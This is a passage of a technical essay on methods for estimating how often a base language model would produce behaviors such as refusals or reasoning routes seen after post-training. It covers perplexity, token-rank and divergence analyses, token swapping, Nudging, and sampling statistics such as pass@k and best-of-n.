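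The comparison is necessary, but it doesn't turn the score into a rate. In the version of the running example where every position has one token at 0.9 and five at 0.02, if all the base model's answers are 60 tokens long, an average answer contains six of the unlikely tokens, as many as the refusal does. The refusal's perplexity is then in the middle of the range for the base model's own answers, yet the base model refuses only twice in 10,000 tries.

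A text's perplexity depends on how unlikely its tokens are, regardless of their meaning, so the same score is compatible with very different refusal rates. About 780 billion different texts contain exactly six unlikely tokens. They all have the same perplexity, and together they make up 17% of what the base model writes. If about one in 850 of them were a refusal, and there were no other refusals, the base model's refusal rate would be 2 in 10,000. If our refusal were the only one, the rate would be 2 in 10 trillion, but our refusal's perplexity would be the same.

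The comparison group also has to be sampled from the same distribution used for scoring. In this example, a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95 would leave only the favored token at each position, so all the base model's answers would have a perplexity of 1.11. The same refusal, with a perplexity of 1.6, would then look like an extreme outlier. Sampling settings like these are standard in work on reasoning, so the mismatch is easy to introduce by accident.

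### Are the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

The best-known use of perplexity for this purpose is a small experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is right. The researchers picked two random problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math contest. For each problem, they drew 16 responses from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, 16 from a version trained with RLVR, and 8 from OpenAI's o1 for comparison. They then computed the perplexity of the responses under the base model.

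Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities that closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled the base model's most predictable answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses. They took this result, together with their much larger sampling experiments, as evidence that all the reasoning paths the trained model used were already in the base model's distribution.

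The comparison group is a strength of this design, and the result is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leads a model to write long stretches of reasoning that are very improbable under the base model. But the conclusion about reasoning paths is much stronger than the perplexities support.

Yue and colleagues explain that a lower perplexity means the model is more likely to generate the response, but this is guaranteed only when the responses being compared have equal length. If the lengths differ, the response with the lower perplexity can be far less probable, as the refusal with the long explanation was. Even a correct ranking of individual responses wouldn't show how often the base model uses the method in them.

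After reinforcement learning, a solution is likely to have low perplexity under the base model whether its method was common or very rare in that model. This is because training tends to make successful methods more common and also make the model pick likely tokens more consistently. Suppose the base model tries a method once in 10,000 answers, and training makes it the usual one. A solution of 1,000 tokens might then contain one decisive token with a base probability of 0.0001 and 999 others with a base probability of 0.95. Its perplexity under the base model would be 1.06. If the base model's own answers averaged 1.3, the new solution would fall at the very bottom of their range, even though the base model almost never uses the method.

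*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La et al., 2025) supports the idea that training favors likely text as such. Using perplexity on MATH-500 problems, it found that RLVR mainly reinforces responses that were already likely under the base model, whether or not they were correct. The paper attributes this to the model learning only from answers it samples itself. When correct answers are improbable, the model rarely samples one, and training may strengthen a confident wrong answer instead. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that the base model had a successful method, since wrong answers get low perplexities too.

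Nguyen and colleagues also scored the base model's text under the model being trained. Before training, they had the base model write four responses to each training problem, and they tracked the log-probability of the correct ones during training. It fell, while average accuracy on the test problems rose. Scoring only the trained model's text under the base model would not have revealed that the trained model had become less likely to produce many of the base model's correct answers.

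The pattern also depends on the training method. *SAGE* (2026) presents a method for making RLVR explore more, and repeats the perplexity test on two AIME geometry problems, with 64 responses per model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model. Models trained with SAGE produced more responses with high perplexity under the base model than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. The paper hypothesizes that newly discovered ways of reasoning appear as high-perplexity outliers, and interprets the result as a sign that training had kept rare kinds of reasoning available. That may be right, but odd wording would produce the same outliers. SAGE and Yue and colleagues each tested only two problems, so neither experiment provides much evidence about problems in general.

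A more direct approach is to sort responses by solution route and ignore their token probabilities. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning, on six benchmarks. The trained model used an average of 2.66 different routes per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, which fits the view that training narrows what a model does. But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) used a route that appeared in none of the base model's responses to the same question.

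One case is a programming problem about finding occurrences of one pattern close to occurrences of another. All 16 of the base model's responses compared pairs of occurrences directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 ran a binary search over the lists. Binary search is textbook code, so once a program has started on it, most of the remaining tokens are probably easy to predict. I would be surprised if the perplexity of those 11 responses indicated that the base model had not used binary search in any of its own 16 responses.

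These results also don't prove that the base model couldn't take these routes. If it takes a route in 5% of its answers, 16 samples will miss that route 44% of the time.

### Traces from other models

Wu and colleagues varied both the source of the text and the difficulty of the problem. They compared ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model given unusually long RLVR training, with its starting checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned that checkpoint on answers written by its large reasoning model, R1, so it is a reference checkpoint rather than an ordinary base model. The experiment can therefore show what reinforcement learning added to a small distilled reasoner, but not what pretraining alone contributed.

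They grouped contest problems by which of the two models had solved them in a large sampling experiment. If only one model had solved a problem, they scored that model's reasoning. For problems that neither had solved, they scored reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each cell below gives the perplexity under the reference checkpoint, then under ProRL.

| Solved by | Reasoning written by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
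|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | Reference | 1.36, 1.60 | 1.47, 1.84 | 1.30, 1.50 |
| ProRL only | ProRL | no figure | no figure | 1.52, 1.32 |
| Neither | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82, 2.20 | 1.75, 2.15 | 1.62, 1.94 |
| Neither | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76, 14.91 | 6.05, 9.76 | 5.98, 9.55 |

Wu and colleagues note that the Claude figures are much higher under ProRL than under the reference checkpoint. They take this as confirmation that RLVR leaves a model unable to assign much probability to fundamentally new kinds of solution, though they add that style and format also contribute to the difference.

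The difference in perplexity probably comes mostly from style. Claude and R1 were working on the same unsolved problems, but under the reference checkpoint Claude's reasoning has a perplexity of 6 to 9 and R1's has a perplexity below 2. This is probably because the reference checkpoint was trained on R1's answers. The table gives no evidence that Claude's mathematics was more unusual than R1's.

The R1 row also tests the inference that Yue and colleagues made. R1's reasoning has a fairly low perplexity under the reference checkpoint, not far above the 1.3 to 1.5 of the checkpoint's own successful answers on other problems. But the checkpoint had failed on every one of these problems in thousands of attempts. If R1's reasoning reached the right answers, then a solution can have a low perplexity under a model that almost never solves the problem itself.

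Wu and colleagues interpret the OlympiadBench figure for problems that only ProRL solved (1.52 against 1.32) as a modest gap. They think ProRL's new solutions came from the thin tail of the reference checkpoint's distribution, and that training amplified this tail. The row above it has almost the same gap in reverse, 1.30 against 1.50. In both rows, the model that didn't write the text predicts it worse by about 0.14 nats per token. A gap like this is expected between any two models that have diverged, so it can't be used to determine whether a solution came from the tail.

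Over an answer of 5,000 tokens, 0.14 nats per token adds up to about 700 nats, a factor of roughly $10^{300}$ in probability. Most of that could come from wording, but the score doesn't show how much does. The reference checkpoint's own failed attempts at the same problems would have been a better comparison, because they would at least show what perplexity is normal on those problems.

Some of the groups are also tiny. The counts that Wu and colleagues report for 8,192 samples per problem imply that the two models both failed on only two AIME 2024 problems, so the rise from 8.76 to 14.91 may rest on those two. Only three OlympiadBench problems fall to ProRL alone. (The groups may not match exactly, since the same counts include two AIME 2025 problems that only ProRL solved, and the perplexity table has no figure for them.)

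### What a high or a low score supports

If a text has far higher perplexity under the base model than the model's own answers to the same prompt, the base model would hardly ever write that text or a close copy of it. This is only weak evidence about the behavior, which the base model may show in other words. For example, Vicuna's long moralizing refusals might well have had high perplexity under LLaMA 1, even though LLaMA 1 often refused in blunter words.

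One can check whether the wording caused the high perplexity by rewriting the text in the base model's style, keeping the behavior, and scoring it again. If the perplexity drops sharply, the wording caused much of the first score. If it stays high, the behavior itself is somewhat more likely to be rare under the base model, though a wording nobody tried might still score lower.

A perplexity in the normal range means that the text is, on average, no more surprising per token under the base model than the base model's own writing. The base model could still be very unlikely to start such a text, or to make the one choice on which the behavior depends. A low perplexity is therefore a reason to sample the base model, but it doesn't show how often the base model would produce the behavior.

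The sequence probability is more useful than perplexity when the text is short, because it is a lower bound on the behavior probability. Suppose the post-trained model in the running example sometimes gives a blunt nine-token refusal, and the base model gives that exact reply, including its end marker, a probability of 0.00005. The base model must then refuse at least once in 20,000 answers on average, which is within a factor of four of the true rate. Adding the probabilities of several different refusals also gives a lower bound, as long as each text is counted only once.

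The same bound is worthless for long reasoning. The reference checkpoint's own successful AIME 2024 answers have an average perplexity of 1.36. At that perplexity, a 10,000-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-1335}$, even under the model that generated it.

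## Comparing the two models token by token

A token-by-token comparison uses the same pass of the base model over the post-trained model's reply as a sequence log-probability does, but it keeps the results for each position separate instead of adding them up. It can therefore show where in the reply the base model would have written something else, which the sum can't.

### Base rank

The usual procedure comes from Lin and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to study what fine-tuning and preference training change about a model. It has four steps.

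1. Give the prompt to the post-trained model and let it write a reply with greedy decoding.
2. At each position in the reply, give the base model the prompt and all the reply's tokens before that position.
3. Sort the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities for the next token, and find the token that the post-trained model wrote there. Its place in the list is its base rank.
4. Call the position "unshifted" if the base rank is 1, "marginal" if it is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if it is above 3.

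Equivalently, the base rank of the token $y_t$ is one plus the number of tokens that the base model considers more probable:

$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{v : p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the reply's tokens before position $t$. At an unshifted position, a base model using greedy decoding would have written the same token as the post-trained model, given the same text so far.

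Lin and colleagues applied this to 1,000 prompts, with Llama-2-7B as the base model and Llama-2-7B-chat as the post-trained one. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and at 92.2% of positions the chat model's token was among the base model's top three. They found a similar pattern for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna, and for Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. They reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted for the three pairs, although the 92.2% figure for Llama-2-7B-chat implies 7.8%.

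The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or words from refusals and warnings, such as "cannot", "sorry" and the first piece of "apologize". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In one reply about a dog breed, the answer "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size were also the base model's top-ranked tokens.

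The two models differed most at the start of a reply. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the chat model's token under the base model fell below 5. The base model's probability for the chat model's token kept rising through the reply and came close to 1 near the end.

### Why a high rank can still be improbable

In the running example, the refusal's 54 easy tokens all have a base rank of 1, so 90% of its positions are unshifted. But the other six tokens account for about 80% of the refusal's improbability under the base model.

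Those six tokens each have a probability of 0.02, and their base rank depends on how the base model spreads the rest of its probability. If it gives 0.9 to one other token at each of those positions and less than 0.02 to everything else, the refusal's token ranks second. Every position in the refusal would then be unshifted or marginal. A summary would show 100% of the tokens in the base model's top three, even though the base model would write this refusal only about twice in 10 trillion answers.

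A low-ranked token can also have a reasonable probability. When many words fit equally well, the tenth-ranked one might have a probability of 0.05, more than twice that of the second-ranked token above. Lin and colleagues describe marginal tokens as still likely to be sampled and shifted tokens as rather unlikely to be, which may be true on average but not necessarily at a given position. Reporting the base probability along with the rank is better, since both come from the same pass.

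### Measures that use the whole distribution

Base rank looks only at the token that the post-trained model wrote. One can instead compare the two models' entire next-token distributions at each position, for example with the KL divergence. The position-by-position values are related to the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole replies by a chain rule, which Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prove in a general form:

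$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The divergence between the models' distributions over whole replies is the sum of their divergences at each position, averaged over beginnings that the post-trained model wrote. Small differences can therefore add up in a long reply. If 3,000 positions each had a divergence of 0.005 nats, which would look like zero on most plots, they would contribute 15 nats to the total, or a factor of about three million in probability.

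Meng and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = \frac{1}{2}(\pi + p)$, and takes the mean of the two results:

$$\mathrm{JS}(\pi, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m).$$

The order of the models doesn't matter. The value is always between zero and $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), even when a token has zero probability under one model, which often happens after top-p truncation.

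The upper limit keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average, but it makes the measure nearly useless for telling how rare something is. Suppose that at one of the six disputed positions in the running example, the base model gives 0.9 to its favorite token and 0.02 to the refusal's token, while the post-trained model reverses these two probabilities and both models give every other token the same probability. If the base model's probability for the refusal's token then falls from 0.02 to one in a million, with the difference going to its favorite, the refusal's token becomes 20,000 times less probable. The Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.54 to 0.59 nats, while the KL divergence from the post-trained model to the base model rises from 3.3 to 12.3 nats.

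### Reinforcement learning changes fewer positions

Lin and colleagues studied chat models. In a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, Meng and colleagues asked the same question about RLVR. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two public models trained from it, using problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The first, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The second was trained with DAPO, a looser variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows each update to raise a token's probability further.

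On the trained models' AIME 2024 responses, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. As with the chat models, divergence was highest at the start of a response, then fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues connect the final rise with formatting the answer and ending the response. Individual responses varied a lot, with isolated peaks throughout.

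These figures are for distributions truncated at top-p 0.7, the setting used to generate the responses, and truncation can hide a difference completely. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.71 and the trained model gives the same token 0.99, truncation leaves only that token in both distributions, and the divergence is zero. Without truncation, the divergence would be 0.09 if the remaining probability were all on one other token. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement on estimated full distributions and again found that most positions had hardly changed, so truncation doesn't explain the main result.

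The difference between DAPO and SimpleRL probably comes from both the training method and how much each model improved. DAPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to 45%, while SimpleRL raised it to 26%. In a closer comparison, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, changing only the limit on upward updates. With the tighter limit, fewer positions diverged noticeably, but the largest divergences were larger.

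At positions with a divergence above 0.1, about 30% of the trained models' top tokens were also the base model's top token, so the probabilities at a position can change considerably while the top token stays the same. More than 80% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions and more than 90% of SimpleRL's were among the base model's top three. Only about 5% of DAPO's had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

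Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly promotes tokens that were already plausible under the base model. This fairly describes single positions, but the exceptions can make a whole response very improbable. If a DAPO response had 200 high-divergence positions, 5% of them would be ten tokens, each with a base probability under 0.01. Together, those ten tokens would make that exact text less probable by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. Meng and colleagues say that these rare promotions may matter for the improvement in reasoning.

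Supervised fine-tuning changes more of the text. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B base model on 42,000 examples of reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model diverged sharply from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did, and these positions were spread over the whole response. It also more often favored tokens that were improbable under the base model.

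In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with base ranks. They turned programming-contest problems into word problems, trained models on them with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and followed Lin and colleagues' procedure. The table shows their results beside the original Llama-2 figures.

| Comparison | Unshifted (rank 1) | Marginal (2–3) | Shifted (above 3) |
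|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The Llama-2 row starts from a pretrained model. The three models that Zhang and colleagues call base models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) had all already been post-trained. Their rows therefore show how a further round of training changed each model relative to that checkpoint, not how far it is from a pretrained model.

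The GRPO models were also trained more lightly than the fine-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues evaluated them after 190 steps rather than about 1,500, with a learning rate one-fifth as high and a small KL penalty. These differences may explain some of the gap between 5.5% and 0.2%. Even with matched settings, a gap in this direction would be expected, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce text from another source, whereas GRPO trains it on answers it sampled itself.

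Zhang and colleagues also compared the words at shifted positions. These included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm" after supervised fine-tuning, and "count", "sum" and "determined" after GRPO. The researchers infer that supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the style of the training data, while GRPO adjusted the reasoning itself. Word lists are weak evidence for this because what a token does depends on its context, which the lists leave out. Meng and colleagues found that "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although the models agreed at the great majority of positions where "the" appeared.

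### The base model never writes the beginning

All these measurements have a serious limitation for estimating a base rate. At every position, the base model predicts the next token from text that the post-trained model wrote. Its prediction for the twentieth token of a refusal is therefore based on nineteen tokens of refusal. If it assigns the twentieth token a high probability, that shows it can continue a refusal, but doesn't show that it would have started one.

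Two base models can assign identical base ranks to the tokens of a refusal but refuse at very different rates. Suppose both reliably continue a refusal once a reply begins with "I'm sorry". The first gives "Sure" a probability of 0.35 as the opening token and "I" a probability of 0.30, while the second gives "Sure" 0.9995 and "I" 0.0002. In both models, the first position is marginal and every later position is unshifted. If "I" always leads to a refusal and nothing else does, the first model refuses 30% of the time and the second refuses 0.02% of the time.

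The same explanation accounts, at least partly, for the fall in divergence over the course of a reply. As the reply grows, the text that both models read increasingly fixes its topic, tone and format. Many of the remaining tokens are also easy for any competent language model to predict, such as the later pieces of a long name or the number of the next item in a list. An unshifted share of 78% would be more informative alongside the share for an unrelated model of similar size on the same text.

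Meng and colleagues explicitly treat the trained model's text as a reference path and measure how the base model would have to change to follow it. One can instead have the base model write the replies and check where the post-trained model would have departed from them. This shows which of the base model's tendencies training suppressed, but it doesn't give the base rate of a behavior either, since a rare behavior will hardly ever appear in the base model's replies.

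A more useful follow-up is to cut the post-trained model's reply just before each shifted token and sample several continuations from the base model. Running the behavior test on these continuations shows how much of the reply the base model must be given before it regularly produces the behavior. If it refuses in nearly every continuation after the first three tokens, the remaining step is to estimate how often it would write a similar opening on its own.

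### Swapping tokens between the models

If two models differ at a few positions, testing whether those positions matter requires changing the tokens there and seeing what happens, because observing the difference doesn't show that it matters.

Meng and colleagues did this in both directions. In the forward direction, the base model writes the response, but the trained model supplies the token at each position where the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeds a threshold. The base model then continues from the altered text. In the reverse direction, the trained model writes and the base model supplies the tokens at high-divergence positions. After a set number of interventions, the model writing the response finishes it alone. The table gives the number of tokens per response that actually changed when accuracy on AIME 2024 reached roughly the other model's level.

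| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, and the first few swaps already had a measurable effect. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader but changed the direction of the rest of the response.

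Part of the forward result follows from the design. A mixed writer that takes the trained model's token wherever the two models differ noticeably is close to being the trained model. Meng and colleagues prove a version of this for KL divergence. If every position left to the base model has a divergence of at most $\epsilon$, the mixed writer's divergence from the trained model is at most $\epsilon$ times the expected number of such positions. The experiment also shows that changing a small share of tokens is enough, so the many small differences elsewhere contribute little to accuracy.

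The reverse result is harder to interpret, because mixing tokens from two models may give lower accuracy than either model alone. On AIME 2025, putting about 31 base tokens into each SimpleRL response reduced accuracy from 12.7% to under 4%, below the base model's own 5.3%. Undoing the training would have reduced accuracy only to 5.3%, so at least some of the loss must come from the disruption caused by mixing.

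*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) takes the idea further by inserting words from a different model. It first repeats the rank analysis on larger models and finds that base models tend to give their top token a low probability at shifted positions. When Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on grade-school math problems, it disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time. The 11% of positions with a top probability below 0.5 included more than 80% of the shifted ones.

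This means one can guess where the post-trained model would differ without running it. In Nudging, the base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, which Fei and colleagues set at 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the model family. A much smaller post-trained model then supplies one word, and the base model resumes. In their example, Llama-2-70B is asked how many of 43 students failed to make a basketball team if 26 were called back. On its own, it answers 21. When the small model supplies "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model works through the steps and gets 17.

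Fei and colleagues tested this on eleven benchmarks of math, reasoning and knowledge. The figures are average scores in percent.

| Model family | Large base model | Small post-trained model | Large post-trained model | Large base model with Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

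Only about 10% of the output tokens came from the small model. The clearest case is a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together. The Gemma base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small model 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. Since the small model could hardly solve the problems itself, the large base model must have been able to work out most of each solution with help getting started and staying on track.

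That is stronger evidence than base ranks, since the base model actually wrote the other 90% of the text. But it doesn't give a base rate. As with a supplied opening, we would still need to know how likely the base model is to write those words, or others that work as well, on its own. The unaided base models were also given only bare instructions, so some of their low scores probably come from replies that never properly attempted the question.

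The inserted words can also change more than style, because the small model reads the question and everything written so far before it supplies each word. On a math problem it may add only "So, let's", but on a harmful request it may add "I cannot", and then the small model has determined the behavior being tested. Inserting neutral words at the same places, or the same fixed words on every prompt, would help separate this effect from that of style.

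A null result from Nudging would be even less informative, because the small model intervenes only when the base model is uncertain. In the version of the running example where the base model always gives one token a probability of 0.9, its top probability never falls below 0.4, so the small model never supplies a word and the base model keeps complying, even though the true refusal rate is still 2 in 10,000. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO changes some predictions about which the base model was confident, and a method that checks only uncertain positions would miss those changes.

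### Does a small number of shifts make post-training superficial?

Lin and colleagues used their figures to test the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 in *LIMA* after getting good results from fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

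Lin and colleagues find that the two models choose the same token at most positions. Where they differ, the tokens are mostly greetings, connecting words and safety disclaimers, while the words that carry information mostly stay the same. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge needed to answer, and that post-training changed how it presents that knowledge. They add that a base model can write the rest of the answer fluently once it has an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". Their success in prompting base models with a few worked examples also supports this conclusion.

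This is fairly convincing as a claim about factual knowledge. A model that had never learned about Chihuahuas would be unlikely to rank the word first just because a reply began politely. The evidence is weaker for facts late in a reply, since the earlier sentences may already contain most of the answer.

Post-training can change behavior a lot even when it shifts few tokens. A single token can separate "I can help with that" from "I cannot help with that", and that token matters more to the person asking than all the others. The share of shifted tokens also depends on the length of the reply. Adding the easy 540-token explanation from the perplexity example to the running example's refusal would raise the unshifted share from 90% to 99%, but the base model would be no more likely to refuse.

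The weakest step in the argument is counting safety disclaimers as style. A model uses "cannot", "sorry" and "However" to decline a request or change course. These words often appear at shifted positions, which is evidence that post-training changed when the model refuses. Most people would regard that as a change in what the model does.

The swapping experiments support this reply. Changing 29 tokens in a SimpleRL response, about one in twenty, removed the whole gain in accuracy on AIME 2024. Meng and colleagues nonetheless conclude that RLVR steers the model toward reasoning the base model could already reach. Their forward experiment only partly supports this, because the trained model chose the inserted tokens after reading the problem and the work so far. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the base model would have chosen those tokens on its own, or how often.

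## Sampling the base model many times

The most direct way to estimate a behavior's probability is to have the base model answer the same prompt many times, writing each reply from the first word. The drawback is the compute required, since measuring a behavior that appears twice in 10,000 answers takes tens of thousands of answers.

One can estimate $q = s_p(x)$, the probability of the behavior on one prompt, by drawing $n$ outputs independently and running the behavior test on each. If $c$ outputs pass, the estimate is $\hat q = c/n$. It is unbiased, with a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. For a rare behavior, the standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{c}$ of the estimate, so precision depends on the number of passing outputs. With 100 passing outputs, two standard errors are about 20% of the estimate.

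The textbook 95% interval, $\hat q$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when there are few hits. With two hits in 10,000 draws, its lower end is negative, and with no hits, its width is zero. An exact binomial interval works for any count. It contains every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower. The table applies this interval to the running example, where the base model's true refusal rate is 0.0002.

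| Draws | Chance of seeing no refusal | A typical count | 95% interval from that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 0 | below 0.0030 (one-sided) |
| 10,000 | 14% | 2 | 0.00002 to 0.00072 |
| 50,000 | 0.005% | 10 | 0.00010 to 0.00037 |
| 500,000 | practically zero | 100 | 0.00016 to 0.00024 |

The chance of seeing no refusals in $n$ draws is $(1-q)^n$, so a thousand draws will usually contain none. It takes about 15,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

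An empty sample still limits how high the rate can be. The highest rate at which $n$ failures in a row would have a 5% chance is

$$u_n = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural log of 0.05 is about −3. Wu and colleagues use this bound for math problems. Even after 8,192 failures on one problem, the success rate could be as high as 0.00037, nearly twice the refusal rate in the running example. After 1,000 failures it could be 0.003. "The base model never refused in 1,000 attempts" is thus a fair report of a result, but "the base model doesn't refuse" doesn't follow from it.

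### pass@k

Studies of reasoning seldom report $q$. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ outputs passes the test:

$$\text{pass@}k(x) = 1 - (1 - s_p(x))^k.$$

For the base model's refusals in the running example, pass@1 is 0.02%, pass@1,000 is 18% and pass@15,000 is 95%. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k is the expected share of problems the model solves within $k$ attempts.

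Drawing exactly $k$ outputs per problem and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Yue and colleagues use an estimator from earlier work on code generation, which draws $n \ge k$ outputs, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ outputs, chosen from the $n$, that contain no success. For 2 successes in 1,000 draws, the estimated pass@100 is 19.0%. Putting $c/n$ into the formula for pass@k gives 18.1% instead, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

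When $k = n$, the estimator does not reduce noise, because there is only one group of samples to average over and the result for each problem is either 1 or 0. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, so the right-hand end of the curve, where people look to see what a model can solve, is its noisiest point.

### Best-of-n and the nearest example

Best-of-n also draws many outputs, but it keeps only the one that a scorer, often a reward model, rates highest. The kept output can show a behavior only if at least one of the $n$ draws did, so its probability of doing so is at most

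$$1 - (1-q)^n \le nq.$$

Whatever the scorer prefers, best-of-n can make a behavior at most $n$ times more common.

There is a similar limit on how far it moves the whole distribution. Suppose no two outputs get the same score, and let $u$ be the probability that a base output scores below $y$. For $y$ to be kept, one draw must be $y$ and the other $n-1$ must all score lower, which has a probability of about $n\,p(y \mid x)\,u^{n-1}$. The log-ratio to the base model is then $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$. Over the outputs that best-of-n keeps, $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, so the KL divergence from the base model is

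$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If the base model has only a few likely outputs, or the scorer gives ties, this is an upper limit.

In the running example, best-of-n with a scorer that always prefers refusals would raise the refusal rate from 0.02% to 18% with 1,000 draws per answer, and the divergence would be at most 5.9 nats. Matching the post-trained model's 90% refusal rate would take about 11,500 draws per answer, with a divergence of at most 8.4 nats. The post-trained model's typical refusal has a larger log-ratio, 22.8 nats, because post-training also changed the wording of refusals, while best-of-n only selects among refusals the base model wrote.

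If best-of-100 answers show a behavior 5% of the time, the base model must show it at least 0.05% of the time. A low rate under best-of-n is weak evidence about the base model's rate, since the scorer may have discarded samples that showed the behavior. Yue and colleagues avoid best-of-n and majority voting for this reason. In effect, pass@k is best-of-k with the behavior test as the scorer.

People also search a large set of base outputs for the one most like the post-trained model's. Unlike a count, this gives them a text to read, and it can turn up a half-formed version of the behavior that the test rejected, such as an answer that complies after a long warning. But the search is another form of best-of-n, with similarity as the score, so the closest match gets closer as the set grows, even if the base model's rate is tiny. A fair comparison would hold back some base outputs and measure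 how close their nearest neighbors are in the same set. Anyone presenting the closest match also has to report the number of samples searched. Yue and colleagues report this number for two solutions by a Qwen2.5-7B base model, which they picked by hand from 2,048 samples on the hardest AIME 2024 questions. In one, the model gets a negative number of residents, notices that this is impossible and starts again. This is good evidence that the base model can recheck its work on such a problem, but a hand-picked example doesn't show how often it does so.

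### When the behavior test makes mistakes

All the intervals above assume a perfect behavior test. Suppose the running example uses a very good judge model that catches every refusal but also counts one in 1,000 compliant answers as a refusal. In 10,000 draws, it finds about 2 real refusals and 10 false ones. The estimated rate is 0.0012, six times the true rate, and drawing a million more outputs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

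Subtracting the false positives afterwards rarely works, because it requires knowing the test's false positive rate to within a small fraction of 0.0002. Checking the test on 10,000 compliant answers gives a rate of 0.001 plus or minus about 0.0006, which is too imprecise. It is much better to read the answers the test flags, since there are only 12 in 10,000 draws and about 600 in half a million.

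Reading the outputs that a test flags doesn't reveal the refusals it missed. If the test misses half of the refusals, the missed ones make up one in 10,000 of the remaining outputs, which is too rare to find by reading at random. A more practical check is to run the test on known refusals, preferably ones worded as a base model would word them.

With pass@k, a single false hit marks a prompt as a success. If one in 1,000 samples is a false hit, a model that never shows the behavior would have a pass@1,000 of 63% and a pass@8,192 of over 99.9%. Wu and colleagues warn that even infrequent false hits can matter at sample counts like theirs.

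Mathematics has a similar problem, because a program that checks only the final answer will accept a correct guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would be right once in 1,000 tries on average, and would find the correct answer to about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each. Models don't guess uniformly, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

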